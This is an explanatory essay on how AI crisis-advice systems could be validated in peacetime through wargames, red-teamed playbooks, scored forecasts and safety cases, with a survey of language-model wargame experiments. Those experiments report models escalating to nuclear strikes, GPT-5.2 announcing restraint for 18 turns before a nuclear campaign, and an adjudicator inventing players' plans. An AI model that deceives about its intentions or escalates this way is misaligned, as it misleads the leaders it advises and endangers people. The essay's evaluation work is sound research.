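# Validating crisis-advice AI in peacetime: exercises, prepared playbooks and track records

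## Why crisis advice from AI would have to be checked before the crisis

Crisis-advice AI assesses an international or military crisis and recommends actions to the leaders who decide. Researchers have tried the idea in simulated crises since at least 2024, and the US military is now building related tools for its commanders. Leaders in a fast crisis have little time to check whether such advice is good. Much of the checking could be done in peacetime by running the system through many rehearsed crises, having it help write plans that other people then search for flaws, and tracking how accurate its predictions are. It is harder to tell whether good results in peacetime predict good advice in a real emergency.

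### An invented example: the seized ship

In a hypothetical case, a rival navy boards a cargo ship in a disputed strait, takes its crew of 22 prisoner and steers for one of the navy's own ports, five hours away. Once the ship is in the harbour, getting it back will mean months of bargaining or an attack on the port. The government whose flag the ship flies has two frigates two hours from the harbour mouth, so its leaders have three hours to decide whether to send them.

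They ask their AI system, which recommends sending the frigates to block the harbour entrance, without boarding any ship, while the foreign minister privately offers the rival a joint inspection of the cargo. It estimates an 80 percent chance that the rival releases the ship and crew within two days without either side firing a shot. It ranks this plan above both a diplomatic protest alone and a helicopter raid to retake the ship at sea.

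### What three hours are enough to check

Staff can check much of this advice through routine work. An officer can compare the ship's reported position with its transponder signal, ask the owners for the crew list and radio the frigates. A few facts will be hard to confirm. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI agents that read satellite images for emergency services, lists the usual reasons: cloud over the area, no satellite pass since the event, an image too coarse to show the object, or an optical camera used at night. In such cases, the staff at least know what information they lack.

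The legal advice can also be checked during the crisis. If the system cites an article of the law of the sea, a government lawyer can open the treaty and read it. Lawyers may still disagree about whether the frigates can block the entrance, but they would spot an invented clause within the hour. Logistics is even easier to check, since anyone can calculate that fifty nautical miles at 25 knots takes two hours.

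Real crisis advice would probably have many more parts. In a December 2024 game about a crisis in the Taiwan Strait, described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI stood in for the US National Security Council. Each turn, it produced a long list covering nearly every angle, including evacuation and public communications, while a human team made a few large decisions on the issues it considered most pressing. A long list takes longer to check, but a staff can divide the work.

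Leaders cannot check the 80 percent forecast by reading a treaty or radioing someone. They can and should ask their own specialists on the rival, but the specialists will also be offering a judgement. According to *AI For Strategic Warning* (2025) by SCSP, a US think tank on technology and security, leaders' intentions are hard to deduce even with high-quality classified intelligence, partly because people sometimes act on impulse. Language models also cannot detect when relevant context is missing, as *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out. If a rival admiral had ordered the seizure without telling the president, the true odds might be quite different, and nothing in the system's answer would show that this fact was missing. An explanation helps somewhat because it can expose a false premise, but a forecast with a sensible explanation can still be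 wrong.

The outcome does not settle whether the advice was good either, because leaders see only what followed from the option they chose. If they follow the advice and the ship comes home in a day and a half, a protest alone might have achieved the same result at less risk. If the rival opens fire, that one failure does not prove the system wrong, since it had estimated a one-in-five chance that the plan would fail, and a raid might have gone worse.

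Decision-makers would try to check an AI's advice during a crisis even if nobody had planned for it. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a workshop at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, on a hypothetical Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The experts were given an imaginary AI assistant that proposed military courses of action and explained their likely consequences. They immediately wanted to know about the system, why it made its recommendations, and how its views compared with those of the people in the room. Such checking uses up time that the assistant was supposed to save. One expert raised the opposite worry, that people might hesitate to contradict the AI, and compared its presence at the meeting to Henry Kissinger's.

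This was a single workshop, held more than two years ago without a real AI system, so it cannot show how a cabinet would treat today's models. But even much better models would not remove the difficulty, because policymakers would have no way to confirm within three hours that the forecasts were better. Chivvis and Kavanagh thought that policymakers' earlier experience and training with a system could determine whether it helped or harmed.

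### Three ways to move the checking into peacetime

An exercise, in the broad sense, is any rehearsal of a crisis in which people make decisions that have no real effect. For example, RAND, a US research organisation, runs exercises in which participants play senior members of the National Security Council and recommend a response to an AI emergency. A wargame is an exercise in which players on opposing sides make decisions and see their simulated consequences. One team might command frigates, for instance, while another holds a captured ship. *Additional Actions Could Enhance DOD's Wargaming Efforts* (2023), a report from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, explains that the US Department of Defense uses "exercise" more narrowly, to mean an event that moves actual forces, unlike a wargame.

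Somebody also has to decide the results of the players' moves, which is called adjudication. An umpire might rule that the rival's warning shot lands wide and the frigates hold their position. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* describes several methods of adjudication, including an expert's ruling, the players' consensus, fixed rules and computer models.

To check the AI system, organisers would give its advice to teams in many versions of the crisis and have analysts record how the teams fared. They could also replay the seizure with the raid or the protest, which is impossible in a real crisis. But they could not test the advice against the real rival. In a wargame, other players choose the rival's moves and adjudicators decide the consequences, so the system's 80 percent figure is tested only against other people's beliefs about the rival. Those beliefs may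 be slanted. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, notes that adjudicators work under time pressure and sometimes steer a game where they want it to go.

An AI can play the rival more cheaply. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) reports on an Arctic wargame that tried this, because human experts are expensive, scarce and biased in their own ways. But Panda and Reddie argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that games played by language models yield data about language models rather than people. Such games are fine for studying the adviser, which is itself a model, but a model is a poor substitute for the rival's admirals. If an AI rival gives the ship back in 80 games out of 100, the organisers have learned how that AI behaves, not how likely the admirals are to give it back.

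A playbook is a set of responses prepared for named contingencies, each with a trigger, meaning the observable conditions under which it applies. For example, if a rival navy takes a merchant ship, nobody has died and the ship is still at sea, the response might be to block the harbour and offer an inspection. A red team is a group of people or AI systems assigned to find faults in a plan or system. Here it might ask what the frigates blocking the harbour would do if the rival sent fishing boats to ram them. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026), which applies red teaming to company boards, describes it as independent testing of the assumptions behind a decision before the organisation commits itself.

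With weeks instead of hours, lawyers, planners and regional specialists can examine every premise the AI system contributed, including its forecast. They still cannot verify the forecast, but they can debate it for longer and with more people. When the crisis comes, it will still be uncertain whether the event fits the trigger and whether the rival has changed since the planners wrote the playbook entry.

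**Scored track records.** A track record is a scored history of one system's advice or forecasts, each recorded before its outcome was known. For example, a government office could file the system's dated answers to 400 questions such as "Will the coast guard release the detained trawler by Friday?" and later score each one against what happened. This tests the system against real outcomes, provided that the record-keeper is independent of the vendor. If events to which the system gave an 80 percent chance happened about 80 percent of the time, that is evidence that its 80 percent forecasts are generally reliable. It is weaker evidence about this particular forecast, because seizures by this rival are much rarer than trawler disputes. Forecasts about options that leaders reject can never be scored.

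All three depend on transfer, the degree to which performance in rehearsal predicts performance in the real event. Transfer is high if the systems that advise best in rehearsed ship seizures also advise best in real ones.

### Who proposes which piece

No single public document seems to set out the whole programme. The pieces come from separate proposals, written for different purposes.

*Design sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the clearest account of the forecasting part. One sketch is an automated forecaster that would turn a plain-language question into precise ones and answer them with probabilities, as well as the best human forecasters do. Another is a scenario tool. The user would describe a situation and a possible action, AI models would play the actors, and a "game-master" model would rule on the results, with the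 process repeated hundreds of times. Forethought acknowledges that nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030, and that biases in the game-master would distort all the results that depend on its rulings. It suggests trying the tool on past events and comparing it with expert judgement, but does not claim that this is enough. It also hopes that a track record on the predictions that can be checked will help people decide how far to trust those that can't. In the seized-ship example, that would mean trusting the 80 percent because of the track record on the trawlers. Forethought also concedes that base rates help least with some of the most important questions.

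These are general tools for governments, companies and the public. Forethought's earlier essay *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) is closer to crisis advice. It describes AI assistants that might prevent catastrophic decisions by helping people make sense of fast-moving situations.

The US Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, set out an AI strategy in January 2026 with seven lead projects. One, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Another, Ender's Foundry, is to speed up AI-enabled simulation. The simulations could be used to test the agents' advice, but the strategy's public text does not call for this. The strategy prioritizes speed. It lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials should remove "blockers", and it ranks the risks of moving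 too slowly above "the risks of imperfect alignment". When the Department launched Agent Network in June, its notice, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, promised commanders options "within seconds", with humans in charge of every decision and rigorous testing throughout. The notice did not describe the tests, and a commander in charge of a decision may still have no way to check the forecast behind it.

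Thunderforge comes closer to the playbook idea. *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* (Defense One, 2025) describes it as a prototype that the Pentagon hired Scale AI to build for planning campaigns and testing battle scenarios. Lovelace (2025) quotes the Pentagon's innovation unit on AI agents that would simulate wargames and "refine proposed courses of action". For playbooks tied explicitly to red-team exercises, one has to look to a neighbouring field. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes both, but for incidents that AI systems cause rather than advice they give.

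Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* comes closest to a full plan, though it leaves out playbooks and scored forecasts. The company asks that every major US wargame that uses AI compare staffs that have AI agents with staffs that do not, under common standards for scenarios and record-keeping, and that red-teaming be added. Scale AI sells these tools and wants the military to adopt them faster, so its claim that they are mature enough calls for caution. The trials are still a good idea, and their results could reflect badly on Scale AI's own tools.

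### Wargames that teach, explore or test

The claim that a system "has been through fifty wargames" can mean very different things, because people play wargames for different reasons. The NATO handbook separates learning games, which give players experience, from analytic games, which give a sponsor information. Panda and Reddie divide analytic games into those that explore a new problem and those designed for repeated play so that planners can draw inferences.

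A teaching game about the seized ship would give ministers practice in using the AI system and overruling it. That is close to what Chivvis and Kavanagh wanted. An exploratory game would be designed to reveal surprises, such as a rival that shows the captured crew on live television. A system might impress everyone in both games without anyone having measured its performance.

Only a game designed to test a hypothesis resembles an experiment. Reddie (2024) starts with a research question, which determines the hypotheses and variables, and designs the game around them. Tecott describes "treatment" and "control" games that differ in only one respect. For the ship, organisers might brief forty teams identically, give the AI system to twenty chosen at random, and keep the adjudicators from knowing which teams have it. The hypothesis would be that the teams with the system more often get the crew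 back without shooting.

Sources disagree about whether wargames can be used this way. NATO's handbook warns that no two wargames are exactly alike, that they do not predict, and that they "are not validation tools by themselves", though they can form part of a validation. Tecott, reviewing an article that also cautions against prediction, thinks the caution goes too far, because if repeated games show what causes behaviour, researchers should be able to say something about probable effects. Validating an adviser this way depends on Tecott being at least partly right. If repeated games support no prediction at all, even a hundred of them give no reason to trust the system more. Still, comparing two groups of teams under the same adjudicators is a less demanding use of a wargame than forecasting a war.

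It does require repetition, which takes time. A traditional wargame takes an estimated 12 to 18 months, according to the U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix* briefing on an AI-assisted system meant to modernise the process. The January strategy calls for the newest commercial models to reach the force within 30 days of public release. If wargames still took that long, the military would have replaced the model before a single game produced results.

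## What a run of successful exercises can prove

Suppose the government in the seized-ship example had tested its AI system in 60 exercises before the crisis, and the advice had worked in all of them. The ministers would probably feel confident. The confidence this record justifies is partly a matter of arithmetic, and it falls as the assumptions become more realistic.

### Sixty exercises and no failures

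Surgeons have a similar problem when a new operation has not yet harmed anyone. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) points out that a complication rate of zero in a limited number of patients is compatible with a real risk, and gives a formula for how large that risk could be. The same formula works for exercises.

Call the system's chance of failing any one exercise p. Its chance of passing is then 1 − p, and its chance of passing n independent exercises in a row is (1 − p)^n. A system that fails one exercise in ten would get through 60 with a probability of only 0.2 percent, so a clean run of 60 is strong evidence against a failure rate that high. The 95 percent upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would have had a probability of exactly 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives:

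p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, this is roughly 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues recommend this shortcut when n is above 30. For 60 exercises, the exact limit is 4.9 percent and the shortcut gives 5 percent.

So 60 clean exercises are good evidence that the system fails less than about one time in 20. A government that wanted a limit of 1 percent would need 299 clean exercises, and for 0.1 percent it would need almost 3,000. The calculation also relies on several assumptions:

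- Somebody decided in advance what counts as a failure, and the graders applied that definition correctly.
- The organisers counted every exercise, including any they would rather forget.
- The system stayed the same throughout, and it behaves in a real crisis as it does in a test.
- The chance of failure was the same in every exercise, and the results were independent.
- The exercises were a fair sample of the crises in which leaders will use the system.

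Poor grading alone can greatly weaken the result. If the graders notice only half of the failures, the 5 percent limit applies to the failures they notice, and the limit on real ones is 10 percent. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), which applies wargamers' experience of adjudication to the grading of AI systems, cites an analysis by Downes-Martin of why wargames break down. He argues that organisers treat adjudicators as impartial when they are the dominant players, and that analysts should study adjudicators' decisions as closely as anyone else's. The paper also cites a working group on wargame validity, which contrasted valid games with games that look sound but mislead the leaders who rely on them, as sixty passes from a lenient umpire would.

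### Exercises that resemble each other

Organisers are more likely to write a dozen crises and vary each one than to invent 60 unrelated crises. For example, the rival might seize a tanker instead of a cargo ship, or take 9 prisoners instead of 22. These variations form a scenario family, a group of exercises so alike that a system that fails one would probably fail the others. Passing a fifth version therefore adds little evidence once a system has passed the first four.

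Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. It converts n exercises into a smaller number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of exercises in each family and r is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always match. With 12 families of five and r = 0.5, the 60 exercises count as 60 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 20 independent exercises. Putting 20 into the earlier formula raises the limit from 5 percent to about 14 percent.

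More versions of the same crises hardly help. With r still at 0.5, a thousand versions of each of the 12 crises would count as only 24 independent exercises, and the limit would be about 12 percent. Sixty crises with nothing in common would bring the limit back to 5 percent. This matters for organisers who use AI to run wargames, because software can produce a thousand variants far more easily than people can think of 48 new crises.

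The value of r is a guess, because a run with no failures cannot show whether failures cluster. Analysts would have to estimate r from failures in earlier versions of the system or in other systems. If r were 1, the exercises would count as 12 independent ones and the limit would be 22 percent.

The formula is also only a rule of thumb here, because it corrects the margin of error of an average and was not designed for runs without failures. Suppose that in six of the families the five exercises either all succeed or all fail, while in the other six they are independent. The average correlation is again 0.5, but the exercises now count as 6 + 30 = 36 independent ones, and the limit is 8 percent. The 14 percent figure is therefore cautious, but nobody can tell how cautious from the clean run alone.

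### A crisis that nobody rehearsed

So far the real crisis has belonged to one of the rehearsed families. A novel crisis belongs to none of them. Suppose the ministers put the chance of a novel crisis at 30 percent. The exercises provide no evidence about those cases, so a cautious analyst would assume that the system always fails in them. Two specialists in software reliability, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the same device: to get a conservative estimate, assume that the system fails whenever reality violates an assumption behind the tests. The worst-case failure rate is then:

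0.7 × 0.14 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.398

The total is about 40 percent. More exercises in the same families can shrink only the first term, so the total can't fall below 30 percent however many are run.

The 40 percent adds a pessimistic assumption to a pessimistic limit, so it should not be read as a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that upper limits chosen for caution can backfire when people use them in further calculations, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Littlewood and Strigini use a less pessimistic formula for a related problem. If an analyst knows nothing beforehand and then sees n successes in n trials, the estimated chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 effective exercises, the estimated chance of failure is therefore 4.5 percent. If the system also failed in half of all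 novel crises, the overall rate would be about 18 percent. But 15 of those 18 points come from the guess about novel crises, which nobody has measured.

To justify a better figure, a government needs crises that are new to the system. It could ask outsiders who have never seen its scenarios to write ten crises, as different as possible from one another, and to reveal them only on the day of the test. If the system passed all ten, the limit for crises of that sort would be 26 percent, and the overall worst case would fall from 40 percent to about 18 percent. Confidence in that overall figure would be somewhat lower, because the calculation relies on two limits at once. The result would cover only the surprises that outsiders can think of, and a real rival might think of others. Even so, the ten tests would teach the government more than another hundred exercises about seized ships.

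Organisers can also slip a few unfamiliar crises in among the familiar ones to test whether staff recognise them and go back to human advice. If staff do, the failure rate that matters in those cases would be that of the human advisers. The 30 percent needs its own evidence too. Planners could take a list of scenario families from ten years ago and count how many crises since then fit none of them.

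### When the real cases differ from the test cases

A difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it meets in use is called a distribution shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much harm it can do. They studied rules that sort cases into two classes, such as a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then has to work for a new user. A crisis adviser could contain a comparable rule, one that sorts proposed actions into those that will work and those that will backfire. Leaving out a term for the uncertainty of small samples, the result is:

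error in use ≤ error in tests + gap + λ

The gap is the largest difference, across all pairs of rules the system could have learned, between how often the two rules disagree in exercises and how often they disagree in real crises. Suppose one rule is "a blockade works if the rival has fewer ships" and the other is "a blockade works if the rival's president is secure at home". If the scenario writers tended to give secure presidents to countries with small navies, the rules might disagree in only 10 percent of exercises but in half of real crises, a difference of 40 percentage points. A system could have learned either rule and scored about equally well in the exercises.

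The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single rule can achieve when its error in the exercises is added to its error in reality. If umpires reward threats that real rivals would ignore, λ is large, and a system that learned from the exercises has little chance of advising well outside them.

The proof has three steps. In real use, the system's error is at most the best rule's error plus the share of cases on which the two disagree. That share can exceed the share in the exercises by at most the gap. In the exercises, the two disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the share of disagreements is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these limits gives the bound. With a test error of 5 percent, a gap of 40 points and a λ of 3 points, the error in use could be as high as 48 percent.

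The novelty calculation is close to a special case of this bound. If 70 percent of real crises are just like the exercises and the other 30 percent could be anything, the gap cannot exceed 30 points. With a test error of 14 percent, the bound is 44 percent plus λ, slightly looser than the 40 percent above.

Nobody can calculate the bound for the next crisis. Researchers can estimate the gap between two sets of cases without knowing the right answers, essentially by training a program to tell the sets apart, but they need samples from both, and no one has a sample of the next decade's crises. The theorem also requires a class of rules of limited complexity, so it suits large language models poorly. It is more useful for showing where the danger comes from than for producing a number.

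If the exercises differ from the expected crises only in their mix of cases, analysts can reweight the results. Suppose 50 of the 60 exercises were about ships and 10 about airspace, but the government expects equal numbers of each. Analysts can then give each airspace exercise five times the weight of each ship exercise. This makes the estimate less precise, because half the weight now rests on ten exercises. The 60 exercises give only about as much precision as 33 equally weighted ones.

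If none of the exercises included an attack on satellites, reweighting can't correct for that, because there is no result to multiply. This kind of correction also requires that the right answer to a given case be the same in both sets, according to Mohri's lecture slides, *Advanced Machine Learning*. Ben-David and co-authors (2010) showed that a program which learns from reweighted examples can in some cases make far more errors than before.

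### Software that must almost never fail

Aviation engineers ran into these limits decades ago. A common requirement for airliners was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single copy fail, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument. After a failure-free test of any length, an analyst with no other knowledge should give only even odds that the system will run as long again without failing. A system that has passed 60 exercises would therefore have roughly even odds of passing the next 60.

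Crisis advice does not have to meet the airliner standard, and leaders consult a crisis adviser rarely, which reduces the number of test inputs needed. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a month and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough even for the airliner standard. However, testers must also determine whether each answer is correct, which Butler and Finelli expected to take much longer than running the program. Testers can check a flight-control program against its specification, but to judge advice about a seized ship, somebody has to play out the consequences. An AI adjudicator can do that quickly, but the test result is then only as reliable as the adjudicator.

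Acting only when several systems agree would help less than it seems. If two systems each failed in 14 percent of crises, and their failures were independent, both would fail in only 2 percent. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program. Combining the versions improved reliability, but much less than it would have if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Language models trained on much the same text may well also fail on the same problems.

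Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the system around the software so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. Under British nuclear guidelines, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants that needed more safety than that had to get it from separate mechanisms. A cabinet could similarly limit its trust in an AI system, for example by requiring an independent human case for any irreversible step, however well the system had done in exercises.

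### Why a failure tells more than a pass

Suppose a good system fails 2 percent of exercises and a poor one fails 20 percent, and an analyst thinks a system is equally likely to be either. A pass is only slightly more likely from a good system than from a poor one, so it raises the analyst's confidence that the system is good from 50 percent to 55. A failure is ten times as likely from a poor system, so it would instead lower that confidence from 50 percent to 9. The system would then have to pass twelve exercises in a row to bring it back above 50 percent.

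Failures also tend to carry over to reality better than passes do. A system that mistakes a simulated coastguard cutter for a warship and recommends firing on it has made a real mistake, but a pass counts only if a real rival would have reacted as the simulated one did. Some failures are the umpire's fault, which is one reason to keep a record of everyone's reasoning. According to *Thumb on the scale*, Downes-Martin considers the reasoning behind players' decisions more worth keeping from a wargame than the decisions themselves.

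Developers can fix a fault they find, but the repaired system is strictly a new one, so its count of failure-free runs restarts at zero. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini thought the only way to rule that out was to run the software for a long time afterwards without a failure.

Repairs also bring smaller and smaller gains, because testers find the most frequent faults first. In one command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

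### Matlin and Riedl: a stress test is not a safety case

Matlin and Riedl (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, think that wargames are good for finding failures and should not be used to certify anything. They are not dismissive of the technology. Both also worked on *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 100 studies of AI in wargames and holds that AI systems are rapidly approaching expert level in strategic planning and will one day surpass it. The 2026 argument concerns open-ended wargames, in which players can try anything they can describe in words. It runs roughly as follows:

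1. Open-ended wargames that use language models are high-stakes simulations, because they model adversaries, escalation and crisis response.
2. In these games, a model's text determines both what an actor attempts and what then happens in the simulated world.
3. This leads to five kinds of failure: decision laundering, adjudication opacity, role collapse, escalation-through-adjudication and failure of strategic imagination.
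4. Ordinary benchmarks cannot establish that a model is safe in such settings.
5. Wargames can expose failures, but they are not themselves safety cases for consequential use.

Matlin and Riedl conclude that such wargames should not inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. For now, they would use open-ended games to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions.

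The seized ship can illustrate the five failures. Decision laundering would occur if ministers who had already chosen to send the frigates cited a favourable game as independent support. Adjudication would be opaque if nobody could find out why the model ruled that the rival backed down. A role would collapse if the model playing the rival's admiral started reasoning like the government's own adviser. Escalation could come through adjudication if the players fired only warning shots but the model kept ruling that the shots had hit. Strategic imagination would have failed if, in hundreds of games, the rival never sent fishing boats to ram the frigates.

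The second premise applies fully only when a model both plays and adjudicates. Human umpires would remove part of the problem, although Downes-Martin's complaint about dominant adjudicators came from ordinary wargaming with human umpires. The fifth premise is stronger, because even a perfect run puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the families of scenarios rehearsed, and only if the grading was sound.

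A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence and open to audit, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how a developer might build one for the risk of cyberattacks. The developer names a possible attacker, a method and a target, chooses specific tasks that test for the dangerous ability, and explains why failing them is enough evidence that the model could not carry out the real attack. A safety case for a crisis adviser has to show competence instead of inability. That is harder, because a model that cannot do a simplified version of an attack probably cannot do the full version, but one that handles a simplified crisis may still mishandle a real one.

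Even a case that a model lacks an ability can be hard to defend. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that a model lacked the abilities it would need for scheming, the covert pursuit of its own goals. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) presents three counter-cases from outside reviewers. One was that the tests of stealth were less independent than their number suggested, the same weakness that turned 60 exercises into 20, and that behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment when nobody can inspect how the model works inside.

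### Should human advisers face the same test?

The best reply to Matlin and Riedl is that human advisers have no safety case either. Even if a foreign minister has handled three serious crises well and none badly, the zero-failure formula gives an upper limit of 63 percent on the minister's failure rate. Leaders have to take somebody's advice, so perhaps they should ask only whether they decide better with the system than without it. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar allowance for robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk because human surgeons fail fairly often.

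Perfection is the wrong standard, as the reply says, but an adviser with a 14 percent limit isn't necessarily better than one with a 63 percent limit. Those figures mostly reflect how many tests each has had. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision-makers who use the 3/n rule to compare interventions can end up with incoherent assessments.

The minister's three crises were also real, which matters a great deal when the doubt is whether success in exercises carries over to real crises. The leaders have probably watched the minister at work for years, and they know how tired or overconfident people go wrong. In statistical terms, they start with a stronger prior belief about the minister. Littlewood and Strigini accept such beliefs only if they have a scientific foundation, and some of the trust that leaders place in familiar colleagues surely lacks one.

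It would be fairer to give people and AI systems the same exercises, as Lamparth, Corso and colleagues did with language models and 107 national security experts in a single wargame. Some errors then matter less, because a lenient umpire is lenient to both sides. Novelty still matters, since a system could outperform the staff in all 12 rehearsed families of crises and do worse in a thirteenth. If its failure rate is 5 percentage points lower than theirs in familiar crises, and 30 percent of crises are novel, a failure rate about 12 points higher than theirs in the novel ones would cancel its advantage. Another risk is that several allied governments using the same system may all make the same mistake in the same week, whereas their human advisers would probably have disagreed.

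Under a relative standard, the developer would still need a safety case, but it would only have to show that in certain named kinds of crisis, a staff does no worse with the system than without it. Exercises can provide much of the evidence for that. In any other kind of crisis, the staff would have no such evidence and should give the system's advice much less weight.

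## How language models behave in simulated crises

Researchers often study AI in crises through games that software can run by itself, because sixty exercises with human players would take years to organise. Some of these games ended in nuclear strikes almost every time and others hardly ever did, even with the same model. Much of the difference comes from how designers wrote the games.

### How an automated wargame runs

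Snow Globe is a program for running open-ended wargames. It comes from IQT Labs, part of a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, describe how it works. A game about the seized ship would go like this:

1. The organisers write the scenario: the boarding, the 22 prisoners, the harbour five hours away. A language model can also write it from a short prompt.
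2. They create the players. Each one is a language model with a written persona, such as a cautious foreign minister. Several players can form a team, whose leader merges their answers into one.
3. The program sends each player the history of the game so far, its persona and a question about what it does next. Neither side sees the other's answer.
4. Another model, the control, adjudicates. It receives both plans and writes a story of what happens over the next hour or month. Adding the sentence "Include unexpected consequences" was enough to make it invent events that no leader had ordered, such as a riot.
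5. The program adds that story to the history. Organisers can also feed in new events, which wargamers call injects. For example, a television channel might show pictures of the captured crew. The players then make their next moves.
6. After a set number of moves the game ends, and the program starts it again from the beginning. The models' answers contain some randomness, so no two games are the same.

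A person can take over any of these jobs, including the adjudicator's. Hogan and Brennen took under a minute to simulate a tabletop exercise that would take a small group of people 20 minutes or more.

The adjudicating model sometimes credited players with plans they had never made. Hogan and Brennen accept this kind of invention because an open-ended game needs somebody to make things up. That is reasonable for a game meant to provoke ideas, but in a test of an adviser, a good plan can fail because the adjudicator misreported it.

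Hogan and Brennen also tried the program on two invented countries that both claimed the same province, running 20 games for each combination of leaders. When both leaders were told to avoid war at all costs, armed conflict broke out in 1 game of 20. It broke out in 4 when one leader was a hawk, told to pursue the national goal even if it took a war, and in 14 when both were. The increase from 1 to 14 is very unlikely to be chance, though the increase from 1 to 4 could easily be. Hogan and Brennen call these instructions personas, but they are really aims, and whether the simulated countries fought depended largely on a sentence stating those aims.

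### Three experiments from 2024

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models as the governments of eight invented nations, choosing from 27 actions. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The simulation had 21 either-or choices, none of them nuclear. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' choices shifted when details of the scenario changed. Unlike Hogan and Brennen, Lamparth and colleagues found that describing the simulated players differently had little effect. Hogan and Brennen's descriptions may have had more effect because they stated outright whether a leader should accept a war.

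Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, asked five models to advise the president in almost the same Taiwan crisis, but in their own words instead of from a menu of options. They collected 20 answers at a time, and a program scored every pair from 0 (identical) to about 1 (unrelated). In trial texts, swapping words for synonyms produced an average score of 0.08 and changing the meaning produced 0.37, so the researchers took 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference. By that standard, no two answers from any model agreed. The researchers also read the answers and found pairs of plans with little or nothing in common.

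The researchers also switched off the randomness in the models' answers and reworded the question without changing its meaning. The advice still changed, and for most models rewording could change it more than randomness had. A minister who asks "What should we do about the ship?" might therefore get a different plan from one who asks "How should we respond to the seizure?"

The models in these experiments are long out of date, so their exact rates no longer matter much, but newer models have also shown sensitivity to small changes.

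### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional attacks to nuclear war against cities. The models received a description of each action but not its numerical place on the scale.

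At least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike or higher in 95 percent of the games, and the level of a threat against the other's cities in 76 percent. Two of the actions above a tactical strike are threats, so the 95 percent could include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that mimicked accidents by occasionally replacing a player's nuclear-level action with a more violent one. In 329 turns, no model chose any of the eight kinds of concession on the menu.

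GPT-5.2 played more aggressively when a game had a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical level in only one game of six and lost every time it met another model. With one, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. In one of these, it repeatedly did less than it had announced for 18 turns, then launched a nuclear campaign on the nineteenth, which the accident rule turned into all-out war. Gemini, its opponent, had just cited this pattern of empty threats as grounds for expecting a conventional attack. Anyone who judges an adviser by a long run of calm games could likewise wrongly expect it to stay restrained.

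Payne notes that the deadlines came with their own scenarios, so the deadline may not explain everything. The scenario texts support his caution. One told the leaders that the side that hesitated faced total annihilation. Another, about regime survival, stated that "all options must be considered".

The scoring also favoured escalation. Each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities earned little territory until one side had used nuclear weapons. Deaths did not affect who won. Under these rules, conceding lost territory and earned nothing, so a model that never conceded may simply have been playing the game well.

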